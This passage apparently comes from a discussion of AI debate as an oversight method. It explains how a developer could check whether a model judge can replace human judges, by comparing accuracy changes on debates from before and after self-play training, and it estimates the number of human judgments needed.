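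A developer who wants to replace human judges with a model could first check the model on a sample. People and the model would both judge debates from before and after self-play training, on the same questions with known answers. The model is a usable substitute if its accuracy changes in the same direction as the human judges' accuracy and by a similar amount. If the change is only about 5 points, as in Arnesen and colleagues' debate training, the check would take well over a thousand human judgments for each set of debates.
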